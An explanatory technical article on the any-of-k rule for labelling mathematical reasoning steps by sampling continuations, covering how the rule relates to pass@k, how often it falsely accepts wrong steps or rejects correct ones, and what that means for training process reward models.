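# Judging reasoning steps by sampling continuations: the any-of-k rule and its errors

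## How a step is judged by sampling continuations

Language models usually solve a mathematical problem by writing out a chain of intermediate steps that ends in an answer. If the correct answer is already known, a short program can check the model's answer. The intermediate steps are harder to check because there is generally no list of correct steps to compare them with. One widely used method is to judge a step by sampling continuations from it. A researcher gives a language model the solution up to and including that step, has the model finish the solution k times, and accepts the step if at least one of the k attempts ends in the known answer. This is the any-of-k rule. Papers mostly call it hard estimation, and they call the resulting 0 or 1 a hard label. Its main use is to produce training data for process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

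### Why anyone grades steps

A solution can reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but labeled each solution by its final answer alone, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labeled correct.

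Solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step are much more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error, if any, in 3,400 solutions from twelve open language models. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, and two largely olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. MATH is a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems with worked solutions, published by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Among the solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates have probably changed, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the sample.

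A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains a mistake but not where, and a long solution has many steps to check. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose among many candidate solutions to MATH problems. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems and did better than the other model at every number of candidates. Because the two training sets differed in size and make-up, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and step labels again gave better results. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in the earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that both kinds of feedback led to about the same rate of wrong answers on GSM8K. However,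 the reasoning behind the right answers was reliably sound only with step feedback or with a reward model that had learned to imitate it.

### What human step labels cost

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed control questions into the work and dropped labellers whose quality slipped. Filtering removed about a quarter of the nearly 1.1 million raw labels. The earlier dataset by Uesato and colleagues was far smaller, with 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions after they discarded about 20% of their data, mostly because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous.

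These problems are worse for harder mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training, gave them reference solutions, and added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to a limit of five. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. That rate makes it impractical to label a million steps.

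### The procedure

Two teams independently developed the automatic alternative. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one version, and *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), by a different Wang, Li and colleagues, introduced the other, called MiPS. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the procedure most fully. The procedure starts with a problem, its reference answer (the answer known to be correct) and a written solution of unknown quality.

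1. Split the solution into steps. MiPS treats every line as a step, while the Qwen team splits at double line breaks. Models differ a good deal in how often they break a line, so for ProcessBench Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-insert the breaks, in such a way that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning.

2. Cut the solution after step t. The problem and steps 1 to t together form the prefix. Drop whatever the solution said after that.

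3. Sample k continuations. A language model, the completer, receives the prefix and writes on until it reaches a final answer, k separate times. The sampling has to be random, or all k continuations would be the same text. Math-Shepherd and the Qwen team both used k = 8. The completer can be the model that wrote the solution, as in MiPS, or a different one.

4. Extract the final answer of each continuation and compare it with the reference answer. In MATH the final answer stands in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference after ironing out differences of notation, such as 0.5 against 1/2. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so an exact match of the text is enough. For programming problems, MiPS runs each finished program against tests.

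5. Accept step t if at least one of the k answers matches. Otherwise reject it.

6. Go on to step t + 1, and stop at the first rejection. The Qwen team deleted every step after the first one with a label of 0.

Labelling stops at the first step that fails, although later steps could in principle get labels too. One reason is that it can be a matter of judgement whether a step after an error counts as correct. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and the algebra after that point may follow every rule while still using a wrong number. Lightman and colleagues also had their human labellers stop at the first bad step. The other reason is that the test applies to the whole prefix, so a failure at step t could come from any of the steps from 1 to t. The failure can be attributed to step t only because the prefix ending at step t − 1 has already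 passed.

Labelling steps this way takes computing time instead of expert time. A solution of ten steps takes up to 80 continuations at k = 8. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled 128,000 solutions with about a million steps in this way, also at k = 8, which would take about eight million continuations if every step got all eight. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of continuations with a binary search. They test the prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, they look for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half, and they keep halving until one step remains. In their illustration, they test the prefixes ending at steps 4, 6 and 7. The shares of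 successful continuations are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so step 7 is the first error. At k = 8 those three tests would take 24 continuations, while testing each step in order from step 1 would take 56. For a solution of M steps, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM. The method assumes that every test is correct, however, and a single wrong result at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half.

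### A worked example, and the two formulas

Math-Shepherd illustrates the method with a problem about a polynomial p(x) of degree 4. The coefficient of x⁴ is 1, and three of the roots are 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find p(0) + p(4), and the reference answer is 24. A model's solution ended in 20, so a check of the final answer marks the whole solution wrong.

Its first step, p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r), where r is the unknown fourth root, is nevertheless correct. It gives p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 6(4 − r) = 24 − 6r, so r cancels and the sum is 24. To label the step, Wang and colleagues cut the solution after it and sample three continuations, which end in 24, 24 and 20.

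Write a₁, …, aₖ for the final answers of the k continuations and A for the reference answer, and let 1[aⱼ = A] equal 1 when the j-th answer matches and 0 when it does not. The two ways of turning the answers into a label are then:

hard label = max over j of 1[aⱼ = A]

soft score = (1/k) · Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = A]

In the example, the hard label is max(1, 1, 0) = 1 and the soft score is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The hard label is 1 exactly when the soft score is above zero, so it is the same for a step from which the completer nearly always succeeds and a step from which it succeeds once. MiPS gives an example of the second kind, in which the prefix is the opening of a program for Fibonacci numbers. One of three completions passes the tests, so the soft score is 1/3. The any-of-k rule would label that prefix 1, the same as the first line of the polynomial problem.

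Luo and colleagues justify accepting a step on a single match by arguing that, in logical reasoning, a prefix should count as correct if any continuation from it is correct, leaving accidental successes aside. A sound derivation from the prefix to the answer shows that the prefix does not prevent a correct solution, whereas a failed one may be the completer's fault. In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. This is close to correctness but not identical, since a completer can sometimes recover from a wrong step. Xie and colleagues name the two resulting errors: false acceptance, when a continuation repairs a wrong step and reaches the reference answer, and false rejection, when the step is right but the completer goes wrong later.

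### The rule as a pass@k trial

The any-of-k rule closely resembles pass@k, a metric for models that write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, took pass@k from earlier work and used it to measure models. A model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the problem's tests. The model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves.

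Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n (200 in their experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain nothing but failures. One minus the fraction is the share that contain at least one success. The average over problems is then an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over repeated sampling.

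Suppose that n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Using the observed pass rate of 0.3 directly gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. This is because (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is the pass rate, is convex for k above 1, so chance errors in the observed rate raise the estimated probability of total failure more than they lower it.

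The pass@k formula also applies outside programming. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) applies it to the final answers of competition mathematics problems, with 1,024 sampled solutions per question at each non-zero temperature setting. The formula also works when the model starts from a question with some steps already written. Suppose this prefix is the "problem", and c of n = k sampled continuations reach the reference answer. If c = 0, then C(k − c, k) = 1 and the estimate is 0. If c is 1 or more, there are fewer than k failures, so no group of k can consist only of failures and the estimate is 1. These estimates match the hard label, so an any-of-k label is a single pass@k trial that starts from a prefix and draws no more than the k samples it needs.

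The label is therefore random. If one continuation from the prefix reaches the reference answer with probability p, then k independent continuations produce a label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1 and k = 8 this is about 0.57, so two runs of the same procedure on the same step will often disagree. A benchmark score averages out such noise over hundreds of problems, but each step label goes into the training data without any averaging.

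### Regenerating the step itself

A shorter variant samples only the step being judged, instead of continuing to the final answer. It requires a reference value for that step, such as an intermediate number. GSM8K's written solutions provide these values by recording the result of each calculation in a fixed notation. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them. The solution records 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 cookies each. To judge the second step, the model is given only the problem and the first step, and it samples the second step k times. The step is accepted if at least one sample gives 96. If four samples give 96, 48, 96 and 96, the soft score is 3/4 and the hard label is 1. The pass@k arithmetic is the same, with "gives 96" in place of "reaches the final answer".

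The meaning of an acceptance depends on where the reference value comes from. If it is the number in the step under review, a match means that the model reached the same result as the step's writer without having seen the step. *MathMistake Checker* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for grading school mathematics that works this way. A language model predicts the next step from the problem and the student's earlier steps, compares the prediction with what the student wrote, and marks discrepancies as mistakes. The paper describes one prediction per step and uses no reference answer, so sampling k predictions and accepting on any match is an extension of its design. If the reference value comes from a trusted solution instead, a match shows only that the model can reach the right value from the earlier steps. The number in the solution under review still has to be compared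 with the reference separately.

Intermediate values are also a stricter test than final answers, because a correct solution by another route may never produce 96. A cruder rule provides some evidence of how much this matters. It involves no regeneration and accepts a step if its number matches that of any step in the reference solutions. On GSM8K steps, Wang and colleagues found that this rule agreed with their own hand labels 75.0% of the time, against 85.0% for Math-Shepherd with four continuations.

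### What the labels are for

The any-of-k rule needs the reference answer, so it cannot judge steps in an unsolved problem. It also cannot judge steps in proofs and other open-ended tasks, which have no short answer to compare and make up 78.5% of Hard2Verify. This is the main reason for training a process reward model on the labels. The trained model scores steps without a reference answer or sampling. For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained process reward models on the hard labels. They used these models to pick the best of 256 candidate solutions and to reward a language model after each step during reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

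Sampling continuations can also be used to locate errors, since the first rejected step is a guess at where the solution went wrong. ProcessBench tests how well a process reward model can make the same guess. The model must identify the first faulty step or classify the solution as error-free. Zheng and colleagues compute its accuracy separately on faulty and error-free solutions. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so a model that accepts every solution or rejects every solution scores zero.

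Continuation-based labels are also used outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to the reasoning steps a model takes when writing software tests. Its criterion is stricter than the any-of-k rule; a first step, for example, needs a soft score of at least 0.5. A process reward model trained on these labels then guides a search that keeps only the three highest-scoring lines of reasoning after each round. For evaluation, human readers inspected all 450 step labels in a held-out set and corrected 46.

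## What the rule measures: correctness or the chance of still succeeding

The any-of-k rule accepts a step if the completer reaches the reference answer from it at least once. People who train process reward models on these labels usually want to know whether the step is correct. The rule's verdict often matches the step's correctness, because a mistake makes the right answer harder to reach. But the rule can also accept a wrong step or reject a correct one, and much of the disagreement about the rule is over what follows from that.

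### Validity and utility

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria for judging steps into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the question, and valid if it contains no errors. It is coherent if earlier steps supply whatever it relies on, so a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from. Its utility is how much it helps to reach the correct final answer. They treat the four as independent by definition, though one step can fail on several of them.

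In these terms, users of the any-of-k rule mostly want to know about validity, but they measure a kind of utility. In factual reasoning, a step usually counts as valid if it follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics, it usually counts as valid if it is correct, for example if a calculation gives the right value. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, counting a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Utility can mean progress, which is whether the step belongs to a correct solution, or value, which is the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point. Continuations estimate value for the particular completer that generates them.

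Human labelling instructions sometimes mix validity and utility. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that contained incorrect information (a test of validity) or made it impossible to reach the correct solution "without undoing that step" (a test of utility).

### Process reward models and value models

Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, similarly distinguish two types of model. A process reward model judges whether the current step is correct, a question with a fixed answer. A value model predicts how likely the solution is to succeed from that step on. Training a process reward model on continuation labels therefore turns it partly into a value model. However, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some authors use "process reward model" for models that estimate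 the chance of eventual success.

The distinction affects how to combine step scores into one score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them reasonably estimates the probability that all the steps are correct. Success rates should not be multiplied, because each one already covers the rest of the solution. If the success rate is 0.5 after each of three steps, the chance of reaching the answer is still 0.5, not 0.125. For models trained on continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues suggest using only the last step's score, which picked better solutions in their tests than the product or the minimum of the step scores. The product and the minimum did better with models trained on labels from humans or from a direct judge.

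Models trained on the two kinds of label also have different strengths. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human labels of PRM800K and another on the continuation labels of Math-Shepherd. Each copy then picked the best of 64 candidate solutions to MATH problems. The two tied at 47.2% correct on candidates from one generator, the human-label model led by 59.4% to 54.4% on a second, and the continuation-label model led by 82.0% to 80.8% on a third. The human-label model was much better at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, with an average F1 of 57.5 against 25.3. The gap came from the harder problems, with scores of 61.2 and 60.3 on GSM8K but 51.0 and 4.1 on Omni-MATH.

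This comparison shows that a model can be fairly good at picking solutions with right answers and very bad at finding mistakes. It does not isolate the difference between correctness and value, since the two datasets also differ in which models wrote the solutions and in how noisy the labels are. Wu and colleagues then multiplied the two models' scores, which raised the average F1 to 63.0, and a single model with a separate output for each property reached 65.5. They call the two properties orthogonal, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says they could be. "Orthogonal" is probably too strong, because a mistake usually lowers the success rate, so the two properties are correlated. Multiplying the scores can help as long as each contains some information that the other lacks.

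### The argument for the rule

Reading an any-of-k label as a verdict on correctness takes three premises:

1. From a correct prefix, the completer can reach the reference answer.
2. From a wrong prefix, it cannot.
3. k continuations are enough to tell which of these is the case.

The first two premises are that the success rate after a correct step, p, is above zero and that the success rate after a wrong step, q, is zero.

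A correct prefix never rules out a solution, because an answer that follows from the problem still follows after true statements are added. At worst, the completer can ignore the prefix and start again. But it may still fail to find a solution. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is only 0.8%, so the rule will almost always reject the step even though it is correct. The premise that correct prefixes can be completed is therefore useful only with a completer that can finish the problem reasonably often.

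A wrong prefix can still lead to the correct answer, because a true conclusion can follow from a false premise and a language model can depart from the prefix. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A completer that checks 481 before going on can still reach 40. Xie and colleagues' process reward model, trained on ordinary continuation labels, scored the faulty step 88.9 out of 100. A second version, trained on labels that did not count self-correcting continuations as successes, scored it 42.6.

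A more capable completer satisfies one of these premises better but the other less well. It finishes more of the correct prefixes, but it also corrects errors in more of the wrong ones, so its labels are not necessarily better.

The third premise is statistical. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the number of successes among the k continuations as binomial, so the chance of a label of 1 is again 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ for a success rate s, whether the prefix is right or wrong. One success proves that s is above zero, but s can be above zero even if all k continuations fail. With a success rate of 0.31, eight failures in a row happen about 5% of the time. More samples reduce the uncertainty about whether s is above zero, but they don't show whether the step is correct. If a wrong step has any chance of leading to the right answer, more samples make the rule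 more likely to accept it.

In the paper's model, a positive label is more reliable when a larger share of continuations succeed, so the label is more reliable for a step with eight successes out of eight than for a step with one. The success rate is a guide to correctness only if wrong steps have low success rates, which is common but not guaranteed.

### Four hard cases

The polynomial problem from Math-Shepherd can illustrate all the difficult cases. The polynomial has known roots 1, 2 and 3 and an unknown fourth root r, and the answer is p(0) + p(4) = 6r + (24 − 6r) = 24.

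A step can be true but useless. Suppose the solution says that the three known roots add up to 6, which is true but not needed anywhere in the solution. The success rate stays about the same, so the rule accepts the step, which is the right verdict if the question is correctness. Lightman and colleagues labelled such steps "neutral", meaning correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and used "positive" for steps that also made progress. In an early phase of their project, labellers often ended up in very long runs of neutral steps that made almost no progress. The any-of-k rule would accept every step in such a run as long as the completer could still finish. One remedy is to measure how much each step changes the success rate. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a score of this kind, which Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines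 the ordinary continuation score with the improvement that a second model gains from the step, compared with the step before. For the sum of the roots, that improvement would be about zero.

**A wrong step that does no harm.** If the solution says instead that the known roots add up to 7, the step is false, but it is as irrelevant as the true version and passes just as easily. A more troubling example is the step "the roots are consecutive numbers, so r = 4". Nothing in the problem supports this. Yet it gives p(0) = 24 and p(4) = 0, and the sum is still 24 because r cancels whatever its value, so the completer has nothing to repair. The false step also makes the remaining arithmetic easier, so it could lead to the right answer more often than a correct step does, and requiring more successes would not catch it.

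**A correct step into a hard line of attack.** The solution could multiply out the brackets:

p(x) = x⁴ − (6 + r)x³ + (11 + 6r)x² − (6 + 11r)x + 6r

Every coefficient in the expansion is right, but to find p(4), the completer must now simplify 256 − 64(6 + r) + 16(11 + 6r) − 4(6 + 11r) + 6r, where the factored form needed only 3 × 2 × 1 × (4 − r). Suppose this lowers a weak completer's success rate from 0.9 to 0.1. With eight continuations, there would then be a 43% chance that all of them fail and the rule rejects a correct step. The rejection would be an error about the algebra, but sensible advice to this completer about which route to take.

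**A step after an earlier error.** Suppose step 2 expands 6(4 − r) as 24 − r, forgetting to multiply r by 6. Step 3 then adds p(0) and p(4) to get 6r + 24 − r = 24 + 5r. Step 3 follows correctly from step 2, so it is valid in the sense used for factual reasoning, but its result is false for this polynomial, so it is invalid in the sense used for mathematics. A completer that continues from 24 + 5r cannot get a number, because r is unknown. A completer that rechecks the earlier steps because r is left over may find the mistake and reach 24. The label on step 3 would then depend on how well the completer recovers from the mistake in step 2.

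### Why many authors label only up to the first error

Because of cases like the last one, Jia and colleagues call the correctness of individual steps after an error ill-defined, and they label prefixes instead. Gadetsky and colleagues give a similar reason for defining their training target as the position of the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues had a further reason to stop labelling at the first mistake, because they were comparing step labels with final-answer labels. When labelling stops there, the two give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Labelling later steps as well would have given step labels a larger advantage and made them more expensive.

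Zhang and colleagues deleted the remaining steps, but Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, because their label recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Both choices fit a property that Jia and colleagues state formally, that once a prefix contains an error, every longer version of it contains that error too.

A prefix cannot become more correct as steps are added, but its success rate can rise. In the binary-search illustration from Luo and colleagues, the share of successful continuations doubles between steps 4 and 6. The hard label can also rise from 0 to 1. In the polynomial example, all eight continuations might fail after p(4) = 24 − r, and some might succeed one step later because the leftover r in 24 + 5r reveals the mistake. Stopping at the first rejection hides such reversals, so the labels look more like judgements of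 correctness than they are.

Labelling up to the first error also fits some solutions badly. It makes most sense for those that go straight from the problem to the answer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object that correct and incorrect steps often alternate in long reasoning with self-correction, so the steps after the first error should not all be assumed wrong. They distinguish error propagation, where later steps build on a mistake, from error cessation, where they no longer do. They used a language model as a judge to label 1.7 million samples. Lee and Hockenmaier likewise expect existing metrics to undervalue passages in which a model identifies its own mistake and changes course.

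### Is one success enough?

Luo and colleagues argue that, false positives aside, one correct continuation is enough. This argument depends on what "correct" means. If it means that every step is sound, including those in the prefix, the argument is trivially right, since a sound solution cannot begin with an unsound prefix. But the procedure checks only whether the continuation ends in the reference answer. If that is all "correct" means, the argument holds only if wrong prefixes never lead to that answer, and setting false positives aside amounts to assuming that they never do.

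Xie and colleagues reply that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not depend on which model continues it, but the label does depend on it. They labeled the same human-annotated steps from PRM800K with seven Qwen completers, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and F1 from 0.52 to 0.70. The largest completer, a general-purpose model, agreed with the humans 63.1% of the time, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed 65.5% of the time. The range in agreement is modest, and it does not measure how often two completers disagree about the same step. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a larger completer is enough to fix the labels.

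The rule's rejections can be defended on the grounds that whether a good continuation exists does not depend on the completer, which is only a tool for finding one. A better completer will find continuations that a weaker one missed. This argument does not justify the rule's acceptances, because a better completer is also better at reaching the correct answer from a wrong prefix.

In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a step's quality as its potential rather than its correctness. They argue that reasoning aims to reach a well-founded outcome, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. Under this definition, labels should be expected to depend on the completer, since a step can have more potential for one model than for another. However, the label no longer shows whether the mathematics is right, so it is a poor basis for telling a student where a solution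 went wrong, though it can still help to choose the next step for a similar model.

### A completer that never repairs an error

Consider an ideal completer that can finish any problem from a correct prefix and that treats every line of the prefix as settled, so it never corrects, recomputes or works around one. Recomputing has to be ruled out because, after the faulty line p(4) = 24 − r, a completer could work out p(4) again, get 24 − 6r, and set the two equal. That gives r = 0 and a sum of 24 without the completer ever identifying the earlier line as wrong.

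With the ideal completer, the rule would measure whether the reference answer is still within reach without undoing anything in the prefix. This is the second half of Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake. The rule would no longer reject correct steps, but it would still accept some wrong ones:

| Step in the polynomial problem | Is it correct? | Verdict with the ideal completer |
|---|---|---|
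| The known roots add up to 6 | Yes | Accept |
| The known roots add up to 7 | No | Accept |
| The roots are consecutive, so r = 4 | No | Accept |
| The brackets multiplied out | Yes | Accept |
| p(4) = 24 − r | No | Reject |
| p(0) + p(4) = 24 + 5r, after that slip | Follows from the slip, but false | Reject |

Xie and colleagues approximate such a completer with a filter. A language model reads each successful continuation, and if a later step explicitly corrects the step under review, the continuation counts as a failure. With a general-purpose completer and a filtering model of 7 billion parameters each, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. The filter cannot fix the label of a correct step when every continuation from it fails. It also misses errors that a continuation can leave uncorrected and still succeed. A continuation that builds on r = 4 still counts as a success,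 so the wrong step passes.

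## Why correct steps get rejected

The any-of-k rule rejects a correct step when all k continuations from it fail. The completer may make an arithmetic error later, pick a method it cannot finish, or hit a length limit before it reaches an answer. It may also reach the right answer in a form that the answer checker parses incorrectly. These failures all lower the step's success rate p, but none of them is evidence against the step.

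### The chance that every continuation fails

Each continuation from a correct step fails with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, so:

P(false rejection) = (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.4% | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 43% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 72% | 53% |

For small p, the formula is close to e^(−kp), so the chance of rejecting a correct step depends on kp, the expected number of successes. Eight continuations are enough when the completer succeeds half the time, but if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the rule rejects more than half of the correct steps even with 64 continuations.

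*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models can revise their own solutions, describes the problem with k = 1. Steps can be labelled with little compute by marking every step of a solution according to whether its final answer was right, which judges each step by a single continuation. Models trained on such labels "hallucinate" errors. If the model that wrote the solutions nearly always fails at division, the trained model gives a division problem a low score before the solution has begun. *GLoRe* replaces these labels with any-of-8 labels, which are meant to approximate a completer that can finish correctly from every valid prefix. The approximation is good at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01, using eight continuations instead of one lowers the false rejection rate only from 99% to 92%.

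### Why an average success rate misleads

If success rates differ from step to step, using the completer's average success rate (perhaps its accuracy on a benchmark) in the formula underestimates how often the rule rejects correct steps. If half of the correct steps have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the rule at k = 8 rejects 0.4% of the easier steps and 92% of the harder ones, or about 46% overall. With the mean success rate of 0.255, the formula gives (1 − 0.255)⁸, or only about 9%. At k = 64, the rule still rejects 26% of correct steps, while the formula with the mean gives less than one in a hundred million.

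The correct calculation averages the failure probabilities instead of the success rates. For whole problems, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where p is the success rate of a single attempt and E is the average over problems. The false rejection rate for correct steps is likewise E[(1 − p)ᵏ], averaged over those steps. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is convex in p for k above 1, this rate is at least as high as the value computed from the mean success rate.

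At large k, almost all remaining rejections come from steps with success rates near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when a model attempts each problem k times, the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with k, but the average failure rate across problems can fall much more slowly, as a power of k. This happens exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero.

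If each continuation from a correct step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail and the step is rejected is (1 − p)ᵏ. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this chance would average 1/(k + 1), which is 11% at k = 8 and 1.5% at k = 64. Doubling k would roughly halve that average, although it squares the probability of rejection for any single step.

### Long solutions and early steps

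Small error rates per step add up over a solution. If the rule falsely rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of fully correct ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The long, self-correcting solutions that Yang and colleagues studied averaged about 7 steps on GSM8K problems and 26 on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. At 5% per step, the rule would flag 30% of fully correct solutions with 7 steps and 74% of those with 26.

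The independence assumption is only partly right. If the success rate pₜ after each step t is fixed, the samples from different prefixes are independent, and the chance of at least one false rejection is exactly 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ). But the steps of one solution all belong to the same problem, so their success rates tend to be all high or all low. False rejections then cluster on hard problems, and an average false-rejection rate of 5% per step would affect fewer than 40% of the solutions.

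Within a solution, early steps are the most exposed because the completer has the most work left to do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares people and AI systems on a set of mathematical puzzles, offers a simple model of this. It assumes that a long piece of reasoning succeeds only if it avoids every irrecoverable mistake, and that the chance of such a mistake is constant per unit of work. The probability of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task. Applied to the unfinished part of a solution with M steps, where the completer gets each remaining step right with probability r, this gives

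pₜ = r^(M − t)

With r = 0.8 and M = 10, the success rate is 0.13 after step 1, 0.33 after step 5 and 0.8 after step 9. At k = 8, the false rejection rates for these steps are 32%, 4% and 0.0003%. The rule would flag 62% of fully correct solutions, about half of them at step 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* warns that real reasoning is less regular than this, since many of its puzzles depend on a single insight. A step that supplies the insight can raise the success rate sharply, which leaves the steps before it at risk of false rejection.

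Wang and colleagues found signs of this pattern with MiPS. They trained a model on soft scores, then used the model's scores for the last few steps to choose among solutions. Including a few more steps from the end improved the choice, but including the earliest steps usually made it worse, which they attribute to poorer estimates for early steps. This evidence is indirect because they did not compare the labels with human judgements.

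Every part of a correct prefix is also correct, so when a step passes, Havrilla and colleagues mark all the steps before it as correct too. This fixes the labels of correct early steps that were rejected because the completer failed from them. The method requires labelling to continue after a rejection, and it can also undo correct rejections. If the rule rejects a wrong step 3 but a continuation from step 6 happens to fix the mistake, step 3 ends up marked correct.

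### False rejections on human-checked solutions

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured where the rule's errors occur. They labelled the solutions in ProcessBench using the rule with k = 8, with two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen math models (1.5 and 7 billion) as completers. They then compared the first rejected step with the first error marked by human experts, counting the position as infinity when there was no error.

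Ding and colleagues call the result under-estimation if the first rejection comes before the true error, and over-estimation if it comes after. Under-estimation always means the rule rejected a correct step (a false rejection), and over-estimation always means it accepted the step with the true error (a false acceptance).

For each question they also sampled 16 complete solutions from the question alone. They call the share that reached the reference answer the completer's "self-confidence", although it measures accuracy, not certainty. Under-estimation occurred mainly on questions with low self-confidence. Over-estimation clustered on questions the completer usually solved when that was the stronger Qwen model, but was more evenly spread with Llama. The rule located the first error correctly mostly on questions with high self-confidence.

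The formula shows why false rejection is more common when self-confidence is low. Self-confidence estimates the success rate before any steps, and a first step that only sets up the problem barely changes that rate. Ding and colleagues treat values up to 0.25 as low and values from 0.75 as high. At k = 8, a correct step with p = 0.25 has a 10% chance of false rejection, compared with 0.0015% for one with p = 0.75. On a low-confidence question, each correct step therefore has at least a 10% chance of being rejected until the solution makes some real progress.

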